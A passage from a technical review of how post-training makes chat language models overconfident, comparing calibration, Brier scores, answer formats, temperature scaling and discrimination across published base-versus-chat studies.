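| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
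| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the prompt held constant, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The average Brier score rose from 0.153 to 0.217 after post-training and to 0.232 with the template, so the probabilities became worse overall even though the models answered more questions correctly.

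Most of the loss therefore comes from the training rather than the template. The template's effect ranged from almost nothing for the small Qwen3 to about five points for the small Llama. For any one model, a difference this small could be noise, since the test seems to have had only about 285 questions, but all six models changed in the same direction. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, which may account for part of the effect.

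The table probably shows calibration errors for the top answer only, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options. Under the four-option method, a model that puts all its probability on one letter has an ECE of half its error rate, which would be 0.21 for the small Gemma chat model. Scoring only the top answer would give 0.419, its whole error rate, and the published figure is 0.421. The published ECEs of the other five chat models are also more than half their error rates.

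Comparisons within the table hold either way, but the comparison with GPT-4 changes. GPT-4's 0.074 after post-training probably covers all four options, and could be about 0.15 if measured on the top answer alone. GPT-4 would then be clearly worse calibrated than these six base models, rather than slightly worse as it appears from the raw numbers.

### Why Llama lost less than Gemma

ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two models had similar ECEs at the start, but Gemma's increase was about seven times as large.

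In every family the larger model was better calibrated, mostly because it made fewer mistakes. A model that is 100% sure of every answer has a top-answer ECE equal to its error rate, so the error rate is a practical ceiling on ECE. ECE was about 100% of that ceiling for the small Gemma chat model and 96% for the large one, 89% and 82% for the two Qwen3 models, and 54% and 53% for the two Llama models. This percentage varied much more between families than between model sizes within a family.

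Developers tend to train the different sizes of a family in similar ways, so this pattern points to the training recipe. It also suggests that severe overconfidence is not an inevitable result of making a chat model. But it does not identify which part of the recipe is responsible, and the developers' own reports don't help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. (They describe this as an illustration and not a complete survey.)

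Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the recipe. They tuned each of three base models on three public collections of example prompts and responses: Alpaca, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture. They used only supervised training, without preference optimization. The ECE figures below are averages over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU.

| Base model | Before tuning | After Alpaca | After OpenHermes | After Tülu 3 |
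|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.051 | 0.242 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.041 | 0.192 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.023 | 0.162 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

The choice of training examples alone can make the difference between almost no loss of calibration and a large one. Mistral's ECE rose by about one point with OpenHermes and by 15 with Alpaca. A dataset's effect also depends on the model. OpenHermes did the most damage to Gemma 2 and the least to the other two models. Huang and colleagues also searched over four learning rates, so some runs may have changed the model more than others. A developer could not safely predict a new model's loss from another's, even with the same training data.

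*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* also found significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning on many of its measures of uncertainty. *BaseCal* (2026) plots overconfidence after post-training in three model families on TriviaQA, where the models write their own answers. The loss therefore extends beyond MMLU and lettered options, although some comparisons reverse when researchers score the answers differently.

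### Did accuracy fall, or did confidence rise?

A model's average overconfidence is

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The gap between confidence and accuracy can grow because accuracy fell or because confidence rose. In the six pairs of base and chat models from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, accuracy rose every time, so confidence must have risen by more. They do not publish average confidences for this experiment, but the ECE limits those averages because it is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the table does show top-answer errors, the small Gemma base model was at most 56% confident on average, and its chat version was close to 100% confident. Accuracy rose by only nine points from the base model to the chat version.

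The two causes are harder to separate when a model moves to a new subject. Suppose a chat model is 95% confident on every subject, and answers 80% of questions correctly on a familiar subject and 65% on an unfamiliar one. Its overconfidence doubles from 15 to 30 points, but only because its accuracy fell. Whether post-training harmed calibration more on the unfamiliar subject depends on the base model's confidence. If that drops from 80% to 65% along with the base model's accuracy, post-training added 15 points of overconfidence on the familiar subject and 30 on the unfamiliar one. If it stays at 80%, the base model is already 15 points overconfident on the unfamiliar subject, and post-training added 15 points on both.

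A proper test therefore needs to measure the calibration of both the base model and its chat model on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Studies that report only the chat model's ECE on a new subject can show that users should trust it less on that subject, but not that post-training is the reason.

### Medicine and mathematics

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested many chat models on MMLU, MedMCQA (medical questions) and MathQA (math word problems). The same chat model was often much worse calibrated on one test than on another. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.129 on MMLU and 0.198 on MedMCQA, and a small DeepSeek chat model had 0.202 and 0.266 on the same two tests. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had 0.218 on MedMCQA and 0.307 on MathQA.

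The increase from MMLU to medicine may be larger than it looks. Luo and colleagues computed ECE separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and then averaged. Subjects with few questions add noise that pushes ECE up. After they fitted a temperature using labelled questions, the four chat models in their main comparison still had an average ECE between 0.08 and 0.10 on MMLU. On MedMCQA, the same correction brought Llama 3's ECE down to 0.036. Some of the remaining MMLU error may also come from fitting the temperature on very few questions.

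But these tables give neither accuracy nor average confidence, so we can't use them to separate the two causes. Medical questions may be harder for the models. The same problem affects a comparison on MathQA, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics had an ECE of 0.152, against 0.358 for the general chat model of the same size. The specialist had probably been trained on many more similar problems, but it probably also solved more of them, so either familiarity or higher accuracy could explain its lower ECE.

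Luo and colleagues tested three base models on the medical questions and found low ECEs, between 0.044 and 0.095. None of the three is the exact base of a chat model in the MedMCQA tables. The closest pair is Tülu 3, a chat model built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the base model of the same size from the previous release, Llama 3. Their ECEs were 0.252 and 0.095 respectively. The difference of about 16 points is the same as the average loss that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured on MMLU. One imperfect pair is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that post-training does unusual harm to calibration in medicine.

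MMLU's 57 subjects could provide a better answer, because many researchers have already run the test on base and chat models. Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report base and chat results side by side for individual subjects. They include law, for instance, only in MMLU's overall average.

### The same questions in many languages

GlobalMMLU comes much closer to the four measurements, because it has the same questions in every language. Huang and colleagues publish results for the base and tuned models in each language, so one can check whether tuning does more damage in less familiar languages. The table shows the effect of tuning on the Tülu 3 mixture for two of their models.

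| Language | Llama 3.1 (8B) accuracy | Llama 3.1 (8B) ECE | Gemma 2 (2B) accuracy | Gemma 2 (2B) ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% → 61% | 0.020 → 0.092 | 46% → 50% | 0.032 → 0.174 |
| Spanish | 53% → 54% | 0.023 → 0.079 | 38% → 44% | 0.042 → 0.219 |
| Arabic | 45% → 46% | 0.025 → 0.066 | 33% → 36% | 0.055 → 0.259 |
| Bengali | 38% → 38% | 0.027 → 0.061 | 30% → 32% | 0.069 → 0.222 |
| Yoruba | 31% → 32% | 0.052 → 0.057 | 28% → 29% | 0.068 → 0.110 |
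| Amharic | 29% → 31% | 0.055 → 0.047 | 27% → 28% | 0.071 → 0.148 |

Accuracy did not fall in any of these cases, so any rise in ECE came from higher confidence. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with Yoruba, a language absent from their tuning data. In their reliability diagrams, tuning shifts the points towards higher confidence but not higher accuracy. They conclude that tuning on widely used languages can make a model overconfident in languages it was never tuned on.

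However, the rise in ECE did not grow steadily with distance from English. For Llama 3.1 it mostly shrank, from seven points in English to almost none in Yoruba. For Gemma 2 it grew from 14 points in English to 20 in Arabic, then fell to four in Yoruba. In all nine combinations of model and tuning data, ECE rose less in both Amharic and Yoruba than in English.

Huang and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as consistent across all languages, but their detailed results contain exceptions. Mistral's ECE in Bengali, for example, fell from 0.070 to 0.042 after tuning on OpenHermes.

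One possible explanation is that sharpening has little effect on a model that is nearly guessing. Suppose tuning acts like a temperature of 0.5, which squares each option's probability and rescales the results. If the other options share the remaining probability evenly, a top answer at 60% rises to 87%, while one at 28% rises only to 31%. The entropy figures fit this account. After tuning on Tülu 3, Llama 3.1's entropy fell by 0.33 bits in English but by only 0.20 in Yoruba, where the model's probabilities were close to an even split before tuning.

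If this is right, post-training may harm calibration most on questions where the model favors one answer but is often wrong, and less where it is close to guessing. That would be a problem for many practical uses, since people are more likely to ask a chat model about subjects it partly understands than to use it in a language where it scores 31% on a four-option test. However, the evidence covers only supervised tuning of three fairly small models. Preference optimization might have a different effect, especially if it makes a model confident where its base model was close to guessing.

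Poor calibration in a language does not by itself show that post-training caused it. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) found that question-answering models were poorly calibrated in languages other than English, but it did not compare chat models with their base models. In Huang and colleagues' results, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were already at least twice as badly calibrated in Yoruba as in English.

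### Questions written after the training cutoff

None of these comparisons uses questions written after the models' training cutoff, when their training data ends. MMLU was public years before developers trained the models in the six-pair comparison, and GlobalMMLU translates the same questions. Some base models' pretraining data may therefore have included the questions and answers, which could make those models look better calibrated than they would on new questions. Part of the apparent loss from post-training would then come from testing on familiar questions.

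Questions written after the pretraining and post-training data ended would remove that doubt. They would also show whether a base model stays calibrated when the subject is unfamiliar to it too. The test would need far more than 285 questions, because the noise in a test that small can be about as large as the loss in the larger Llama 3.1.

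## How much does the answer format change the result?

The answer format greatly changes how much worse calibrated chat models measure as than their base models, and in some formats the chat models are better calibrated. When both models answer directly, with an option's letter, a word or a sentence, the chat models are usually worse calibrated. The result is much less clear when researchers score the text of each option, or when the models reason step by step before answering.

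### One question, three confidences

Oh and Hwang compare three ways to read a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer:

- **Letter:** the answer-token probability of the option's letter.
- **Summed logits:** the scores of all the tokens in an option's text are added up. If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, this is the same as multiplying the probabilities.
- **Lowest logit:** only the least probable token in the option's text counts.

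The three can differ widely on a single question. One MMLU question that Oh and Hwang mention has four options that differ only in the exponent: 2.2 × 10¹¹, 10¹⁴, 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ kilograms. Suppose a model gives the opening "2.2" a probability of 5%, because those digits are hard to guess. It then gives 40% to the exponent 14, 20% to 16, 4% to 11 and 2% to 20, and is certain of everything else in the text. The table shows the resulting confidences, rescaled to add up to 100%. These numbers are invented, including those for the letters.

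| Option | Letter | Summed logits | Lowest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg | 80% | 61% | 31% |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ kg | 15% | 30% | 31% |
| 2.2 × 10¹¹ kg | 3% | 6% | 25% |
| 2.2 × 10²⁰ kg | 2% | 3% | 13% |

The unlikely "2.2" has no effect on the summed scores, because all four options share it and it cancels out in the rescaling. But it does affect the lowest-logit scores. The model's two most probable exponents are both more probable than "2.2", so both options score 5%, even though the model gives one exponent a higher probability than the other. Oh and Hwang introduced this method to emphasize the differences between similar options, but it hides them when the options share a token that is less probable than the tokens that differ.

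Summed logits have a different problem with long options, where many small differences between tokens can make a base model look very overconfident. Suppose two possible endings to a story have 20 tokens each, and the model gives every token 50% in one ending and 40% in the other. The first ending is then about 87 times as probable as the second, so if there are no other options, the model's confidence in it is 99%.

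### Is static calibration error stricter?

Oh and Hwang tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts included no worked examples. The benchmarks were MMLU, MedMCQA, ARC-Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description).

With summed logits, post-training lowered the ECE in some cases. Examples are OLMo-7B and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 on HellaSwag, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MMLU's humanities subjects. In the same cases, static calibration error (SCE), the average of the errors for the separate option labels, rose or hardly changed. Its formula is:

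$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_{m,k}) - \text{conf}(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

K is the number of labels, N the number of questions and M the number of bins. B_{m,k} is the set of questions for which the model's probability for label k falls in bin m. Within that set, conf is the average probability the model gives label k, and acc is the fraction of questions whose right answer is k.

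Whether post-training raised or lowered SCE also depended on how Oh and Hwang measured confidence. With the lowest logit, post-training reduced SCE in four cases, by 1.25% and 2.67% for the smaller Llama 3 and by 6.08% and 6.28% for Mistral-7B, on HellaSwag and PIQA respectively. With letters, SCE rose for every model on every task. They conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration under "stricter analysis conditions", meaning letters combined with SCE.

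"Stricter" is not quite the right word. SCE does catch errors that ECE misses, since overconfidence in one letter can't cancel underconfidence in another. However, SCE can also miss an error that ECE catches, as in this invented example:

| | Probabilities of the four options | How often each option is right |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the questions | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% |
| The other half | 50%, 40%, 10%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

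Suppose the options appear under all the letters equally often, and each probability has its own bin. Options with a probability of 40% are right 30% of the time in one half and 50% in the other, which averages to 40%. The same happens at 10%, so the SCE is zero. But the model's top answer is overconfident by ten percentage points on half of the questions, which gives an ECE of 0.05. A model can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

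Scoring a model by option letter can also measure its bias toward particular letters, so it isn't a stricter test than scoring by option text. A model may assign extra probability to a particular letter whatever the option says, and SCE counts this as calibration error. If post-training strengthens the bias, SCE can rise for reasons other than general overconfidence. Oh and Hwang do not separate the two effects.

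They also chose to focus on SCE after seeing that it rose consistently with summed logits, whereas ECE sometimes fell. The uniform result for letters is still good evidence of harm, since it covers seven models and very different tasks. But it applies to only one measure of calibration, which was chosen partly based on the results.

The size of these changes is hard to judge because Oh and Hwang mostly report them as percentages of the starting error. A 6% fall could be a drop from 0.100 to 0.094, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 counts as 200%. This also affects their ranking of models with letter answers, in which OLMo-7B had the largest relative rise on every task and Qwen2 the smallest. They attribute the stable ranking mainly to differences in training data and algorithms. That fits the large differences between model families in the six-pair comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues,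 but a model with a very low starting error would also rank high.

### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

A base model may know the answer to a multiple-choice question but be unlikely to reply with a letter. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty by splitting the probability of a reply into two factors:

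$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}, \text{format}) \times p(\text{format} \mid \text{question})$$

The result depends on how uncertain the model is about the answer once it has settled on a format, such as replying with a letter. It also depends on how uncertain the model is about the format, since it might instead begin with "Let's think step by step".

He and colleagues measure confidence as a letter's probability among all possible next tokens, without rescaling it among the answer letters. Suppose a base model puts 40% of its probability on the four letters, including 30% on B. Its measured confidence in B is 30%, although B has 75% of the probability assigned to the letters. If such answers are right 75% of the time, the model looks 45 points underconfident even though its choice among the options is perfectly calibrated.

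The experiments compared base models from the first two LLaMA families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The seven tasks included MMLU, logic problems, toxic comments and film reviews, and the prompts contained either no worked examples or a few, usually five. The prompt asked for the answer as either a plain letter or a letter in brackets. The bracketed version ended with an opening bracket, which makes a letter the natural next token.

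Without examples or the bracket, the base models put little probability on any letter, so they were underconfident on MMLU and had a high ECE. Five examples raised that probability and brought the models' confidence close to their accuracy. Examples made less difference when the prompt already included the bracket. Much of the base models' apparent miscalibration therefore came from uncertainty about the format.

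The chat models were already likely to reply with a letter, and they were overconfident on MMLU with or without examples. Averaged over all tasks and both formats, every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model. In larger models, the accuracy gap between base and chat versions shrank or reversed but the calibration gap remained, so lower accuracy can't be the general explanation for the chat models' worse calibration.

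On some tasks where the base model was underconfident without examples, however, its chat model had the lower ECE. A researcher who tested only that condition could conclude that post-training had improved calibration. Adding examples could correct the base models' underconfidence, and the chat models' apparent advantage sometimes disappeared, as on HellaSwag.

He and colleagues then tried to change the format without changing the answers. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on Quora Question Pairs, a set of question pairs with labels saying whether the two are duplicates, and made three versions:

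- one trained only to produce the opening bracket
- one trained only to produce the correct letter after it
- one trained on both

On MMLU, the bracket-only version without any examples had about the same accuracy, ECE and average confidence as the base model with five examples. The two versions trained on the letters were overconfident. Quora Question Pairs is a narrow task that doesn't cover law, physics or medicine, so learning to answer it confidently evidently made the model overconfident on very different tasks.

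This is some of the most direct evidence that overconfidence can spread to unfamiliar tasks, but it comes from one model and one training set. The two factors were also not fully separated, because training on either the bracket or the letters affected the other. He and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, since it is unclear how to separate format from answer in free-form replies.

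### A word, a sentence or a chain of thought

Nakkiran and colleagues used open questions instead of lettered choices. They ran more than 650 evaluations of base and chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia and fact sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, the second of which consists mostly of competition-level problems. Models answered in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). Every prompt contained five examples in the required style.

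The researchers estimated each model's confidence by sampling 50 replies per question, and counted the most common answer as the model's answer. Only the base models' word and sentence answers were reliably well calibrated across the four sets. Many chat models were miscalibrated in all three styles, usually because they were overconfident.

The table gives calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for three sizes of Qwen3. The metric is SmoothECE, set to behave much like ordinary ECE with bins five percentage points wide.

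| Model | Base, word | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Chat, word | Chat, sentence | Chat, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

Whether the base models answered in a word or a sentence made almost no difference. The chat models had an error of about 0.5 when they answered in sentences, many times that of the base models.

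The chat models' one-word figures may be unreliable. An error of 0.95 would normally mean that nearly all the samples agreed and nearly all the answers were wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the prompts usually produced the intended style, but models, especially Qwen models, sometimes reasoned step by step when asked for a single word. The researchers excluded these long replies from the one-word results on mathematics, so the remaining short replies may be unrepresentative, and some may not have been real attempts to solve the problem.

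With a chain of thought, the order reversed, and all three chat models had lower calibration error than their base models. The base models were generally underconfident, while the chat models were overconfident on this set. An unsigned measure such as ECE shows the drop in error after post-training but not the change from underconfidence to overconfidence. On the easier GSM8K problems, even the chat models were underconfident with a chain of thought.

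The underconfidence comes partly from measuring accuracy by whether the most common answer is right. If 30 of 50 replies give that answer, the confidence is 60%. On GSM8K, a reasoning base model's most common answer was almost always right, even when the samples agreed only weakly. If it were right 95% of the time at 60% agreement, the model would be 35 points underconfident. But a single reply would be right on roughly 60% of such questions, so the agreement would be a fairly good guide to that reply's accuracy.

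Higher accuracy probably explains part of the chat models' improvement when they reason, because the error rate limits how overconfident a model can be. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models beyond this limit. A low error in a reasoning chat model may therefore reflect good mathematics more than good judgment of its own uncertainty. (Their theory predicts that chains of thought can break calibration, for reasons that belong with the causes of the loss.)

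### When the first token is not the answer

Reading confidence from a letter's probability assumes that the model would actually give the answer with the most probable letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on six chat models by comparing the most probable letter at the start of the reply with the option the model chose in its full written reply. The MMLU prompt asked for a single letter and included no examples.

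| Chat model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral v0.1 (7B) | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral v0.2 (7B) | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions. For Mistral v0.2, their accuracy differs by only 0.4 points, but they give different results on about one question in ten. For the smallest Llama 2, more than half of the letter confidences belong to an answer the model did not write. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found both a mismatch of this kind for this model and generally higher MMLU scores for written answers.

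Some mismatches occur because a chat model starts with a phrase such as "Sure" before it answers, and others because it refuses to answer. The smallest Llama 2 refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but a researcher could still take the most probable letter from its first token and count it as an answer. The model's mismatch rate reached 66.2% on opinion questions, where refusals were more common.

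The wording of the prompt also affected which letters the first-token method produced. For the largest Llama 2, the method produced C about 85% of the time when the opinion prompt included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", and 32% of the time when the prompt had no sample and instructed the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers to the prompt with the sample were spread more evenly. Written answers were also more consistent than first-token choices across ten random orderings of the options for five of the six models.

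Wang and colleagues did not measure calibration or test base models, so their results do not show that letter-based studies exaggerate the effect of post-training. A model's confidence in the letters it chooses may match how often those letters are correct. But when its written answer differs from the letter, that confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer a user reads is correct.

These six models are old, and the problem may be smaller in newer ones. In the 2026 tests by Müller and colleagues, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the answer letters when given a suitable prompt, so they were unlikely to open with a word such as "Sure". The most probable letter may still differ from the written answer. If a model reasons before it answers, its first token usually doesn't indicate its final choice.

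### Which comparisons are fair?

Measuring the effect of post-training requires giving the base and chat models the same questions and prompt, and both must be likely to answer in the required form. The five-example tests by He and colleagues nearly meet these conditions. The examples greatly reduced the base models' uncertainty about the format, but the chat models were still overconfident. The word and sentence tests by Nakkiran and colleagues support the same conclusion for open questions, although the chat models also received explicit instructions and a chat template.

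Comparing each model under the prompt that suits it best shows which model's confidences are more trustworthy in practice, but any difference then combines the effects of training and prompt. Researchers can separate these effects by also testing the chat model with the base model's prompt, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. Testing the base model with the chat model's prompt is less informative if the base model rarely answers in the required form.

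Comparisons based on answer letters should report how much probability each model puts on the letters and how often the chat model's most probable letter matches its written answer. Rescaling the letter probabilities avoids penalizing a base model for rarely replying with a letter, but the result may then depend on an unrepresentative part of the model's predictions, as in the tests by Müller and colleagues. It is safer to change the prompt until most of the probability is on the letters and then check whether the result still holds.

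Worked examples show a base model how to answer, but they also make the task less unfamiliar because they usually come from the same test. Examples from an unrelated task could teach the format without giving the model information about the new subject. The bracket-only experiment suggests this could work, since training on pairs of Quora questions taught the model the format for MMLU without harming its calibration there.

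## Does post-training remove knowledge of what is right, or only inflate confidence?

Even in fair comparisons, chat models are usually more overconfident than their base models when they answer directly. But if post-training raises confidence on every question, and right answers tend to keep higher confidence than wrong ones, a user can still find many of the mistakes by checking the least confident answers first. Lowering confidence on every answer will not restore the ranking of right answers above wrong ones if post-training has scrambled it.

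The few studies that test both the base and chat versions of a model suggest that post-training mostly preserves discrimination, the tendency to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination held steady or rose in a study of eight base-chat pairs. It fell slightly in two studies of one pair each, but the chat model was also more accurate in both, which makes the fall hard to interpret.

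### Three parts of the Brier score

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) describes a model that gives 90% confidence to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, since its answers at 80% are never right, but anyone who rejects answers below 85% avoids every mistake. Conversely, a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding mistakes.

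A standard formula separates the two properties within the Brier score. Sort the answers into groups with equal confidence. Group k contains n_k of the N answers, with confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and ā is the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

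The calibration term is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and the formula subtracts it because a larger difference is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% confidence to the other 50, 25 of which are right. The table compares this model with two invented chat models that give the same answers.

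| Model | Confidence in the two groups | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Chat, inflated | 98% and 78% | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.212 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Chat, order lost | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two chat models have almost the same Brier score, but the one with inflated confidence has kept all of the base model's information about which answers are right. The other has a perfect ECE even though it has lost that information. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which tests 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, uses ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC because weak predictions can have a low ECE.

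In the six-pair comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, both the Brier score and the ECE rose after post-training. Worse calibration explains at least part of the rise in the Brier score, but we cannot tell from these two scores whether resolution also fell.

Resolution is also hard to measure in a very confident model. If nearly all the confidences are above 90%, ten equal-width bins put nearly all the answers into one group, and the measured resolution is close to zero even if answers at 99.99% are right far more often than answers at 92%. AUROC would detect that difference because it ranks answers by their exact confidence.

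### What a temperature does to the order

Temperature scaling can undo inflated confidence, but whether it preserves the ranking of answers by confidence depends on the number of options. With two options, the log-odds of a fixed option, say "true", equal its logit minus the other option's logit. Dividing the logits by T shrinks this difference by the same factor for every question, so the questions stay in the same order. On true/false questions, temperature scaling therefore changes the ECE but not the AUROC.

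With more options, the probability of the top answer depends on how far each rival is behind it. If rival j is d_j logits behind, the top answer's probability is

$$p_{\text{top}}(T) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

Take two four-option questions:

| Rivals of the top answer | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One serious rival, 1 logit behind, and two negligible ones | 0.73 | 0.60 |
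| Three rivals, each 2.2 logits behind | 0.75 | 0.45 |

At T = 1, the model is slightly more confident on the question with three strong alternatives than on the question with only one. Raising the temperature makes all three alternatives more probable, so the top answer loses far more probability on that question than on the other. Above a temperature of about 1.09, the model is more confident on the question with one strong alternative. Changing the temperature can therefore raise or lower the AUROC on a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

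It is unclear how often this matters. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example with three options but argues that temperature scaling can improve the ranking only for a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, those that tie exactly at the fitted temperature. That condition looks too narrow, because two questions change places if they tie at any single temperature between 1 and the fitted one. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses the effect by choosing the temperature that makes a classifier best at rejecting its own mistakes. It also points out that ranking by the gap between the two highest logits gives the same order at every temperature, so researchers can use that gap to avoid the effect.

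Some other recalibration methods do more damage to the ranking of predictions by confidence. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin, which leaves only about ten different values. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning lowered the AUROC.

### Overconfident chat models that still predict their mistakes

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun or blank). They used two prompts without worked examples and collected almost 600,000 replies. For each reply, they recorded the probability of the token for the answer letter the model wrote. Their confidences so apply to the answers a user would read, unlike those in studies that take the most probable first token.

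Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but the ten most accurate ones gave significantly higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones in 99 of 100 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The other four did so in 20 of 40. The table shows averages for nine of the models.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon (7B) | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 40.6% | 0.573 |
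| Llama 2 (70B) | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (r = 0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (r = −0.21). Plaut and colleagues expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as models become more capable. The evidence on calibration is weak because, with only 14 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. In the six-pair comparison, the larger and more accurate model in each family was also better calibrated.

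Discrimination depends on more than accuracy. SOLAR, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral were nearly equally accurate, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. A model may also detect its own errors well on one benchmark and poorly on another of similar difficulty. The models were about as accurate on WinoGrande as on HellaSwag, but their average AUROC was 0.579 on WinoGrande and 0.678 on HellaSwag.

The models' confidence still held enough information to help decide when to answer. In one experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and abstaining scored 0. Under these rules, a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds. An overconfident model would answer too often at that threshold, so the researchers chose a threshold for each model using 20 questions with known answers. Per 100 questions, the score rose from 35.2 to 46.5 for the larger Llama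 3 and from 60.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the gains for these two models were negligible.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that the better chat models still have plenty of this information. But they did not test any base models, so they can't tell whether post-training removed some of it.

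### Discrimination before and after post-training

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on an unusual task. Given ten facts about a US resident, such as age and place of birth, each model had to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts don't determine income, so even an ideal model would often be unsure. The prompt offered two lettered options and no worked examples. The test covered 160,000 people from a 2018 census survey.

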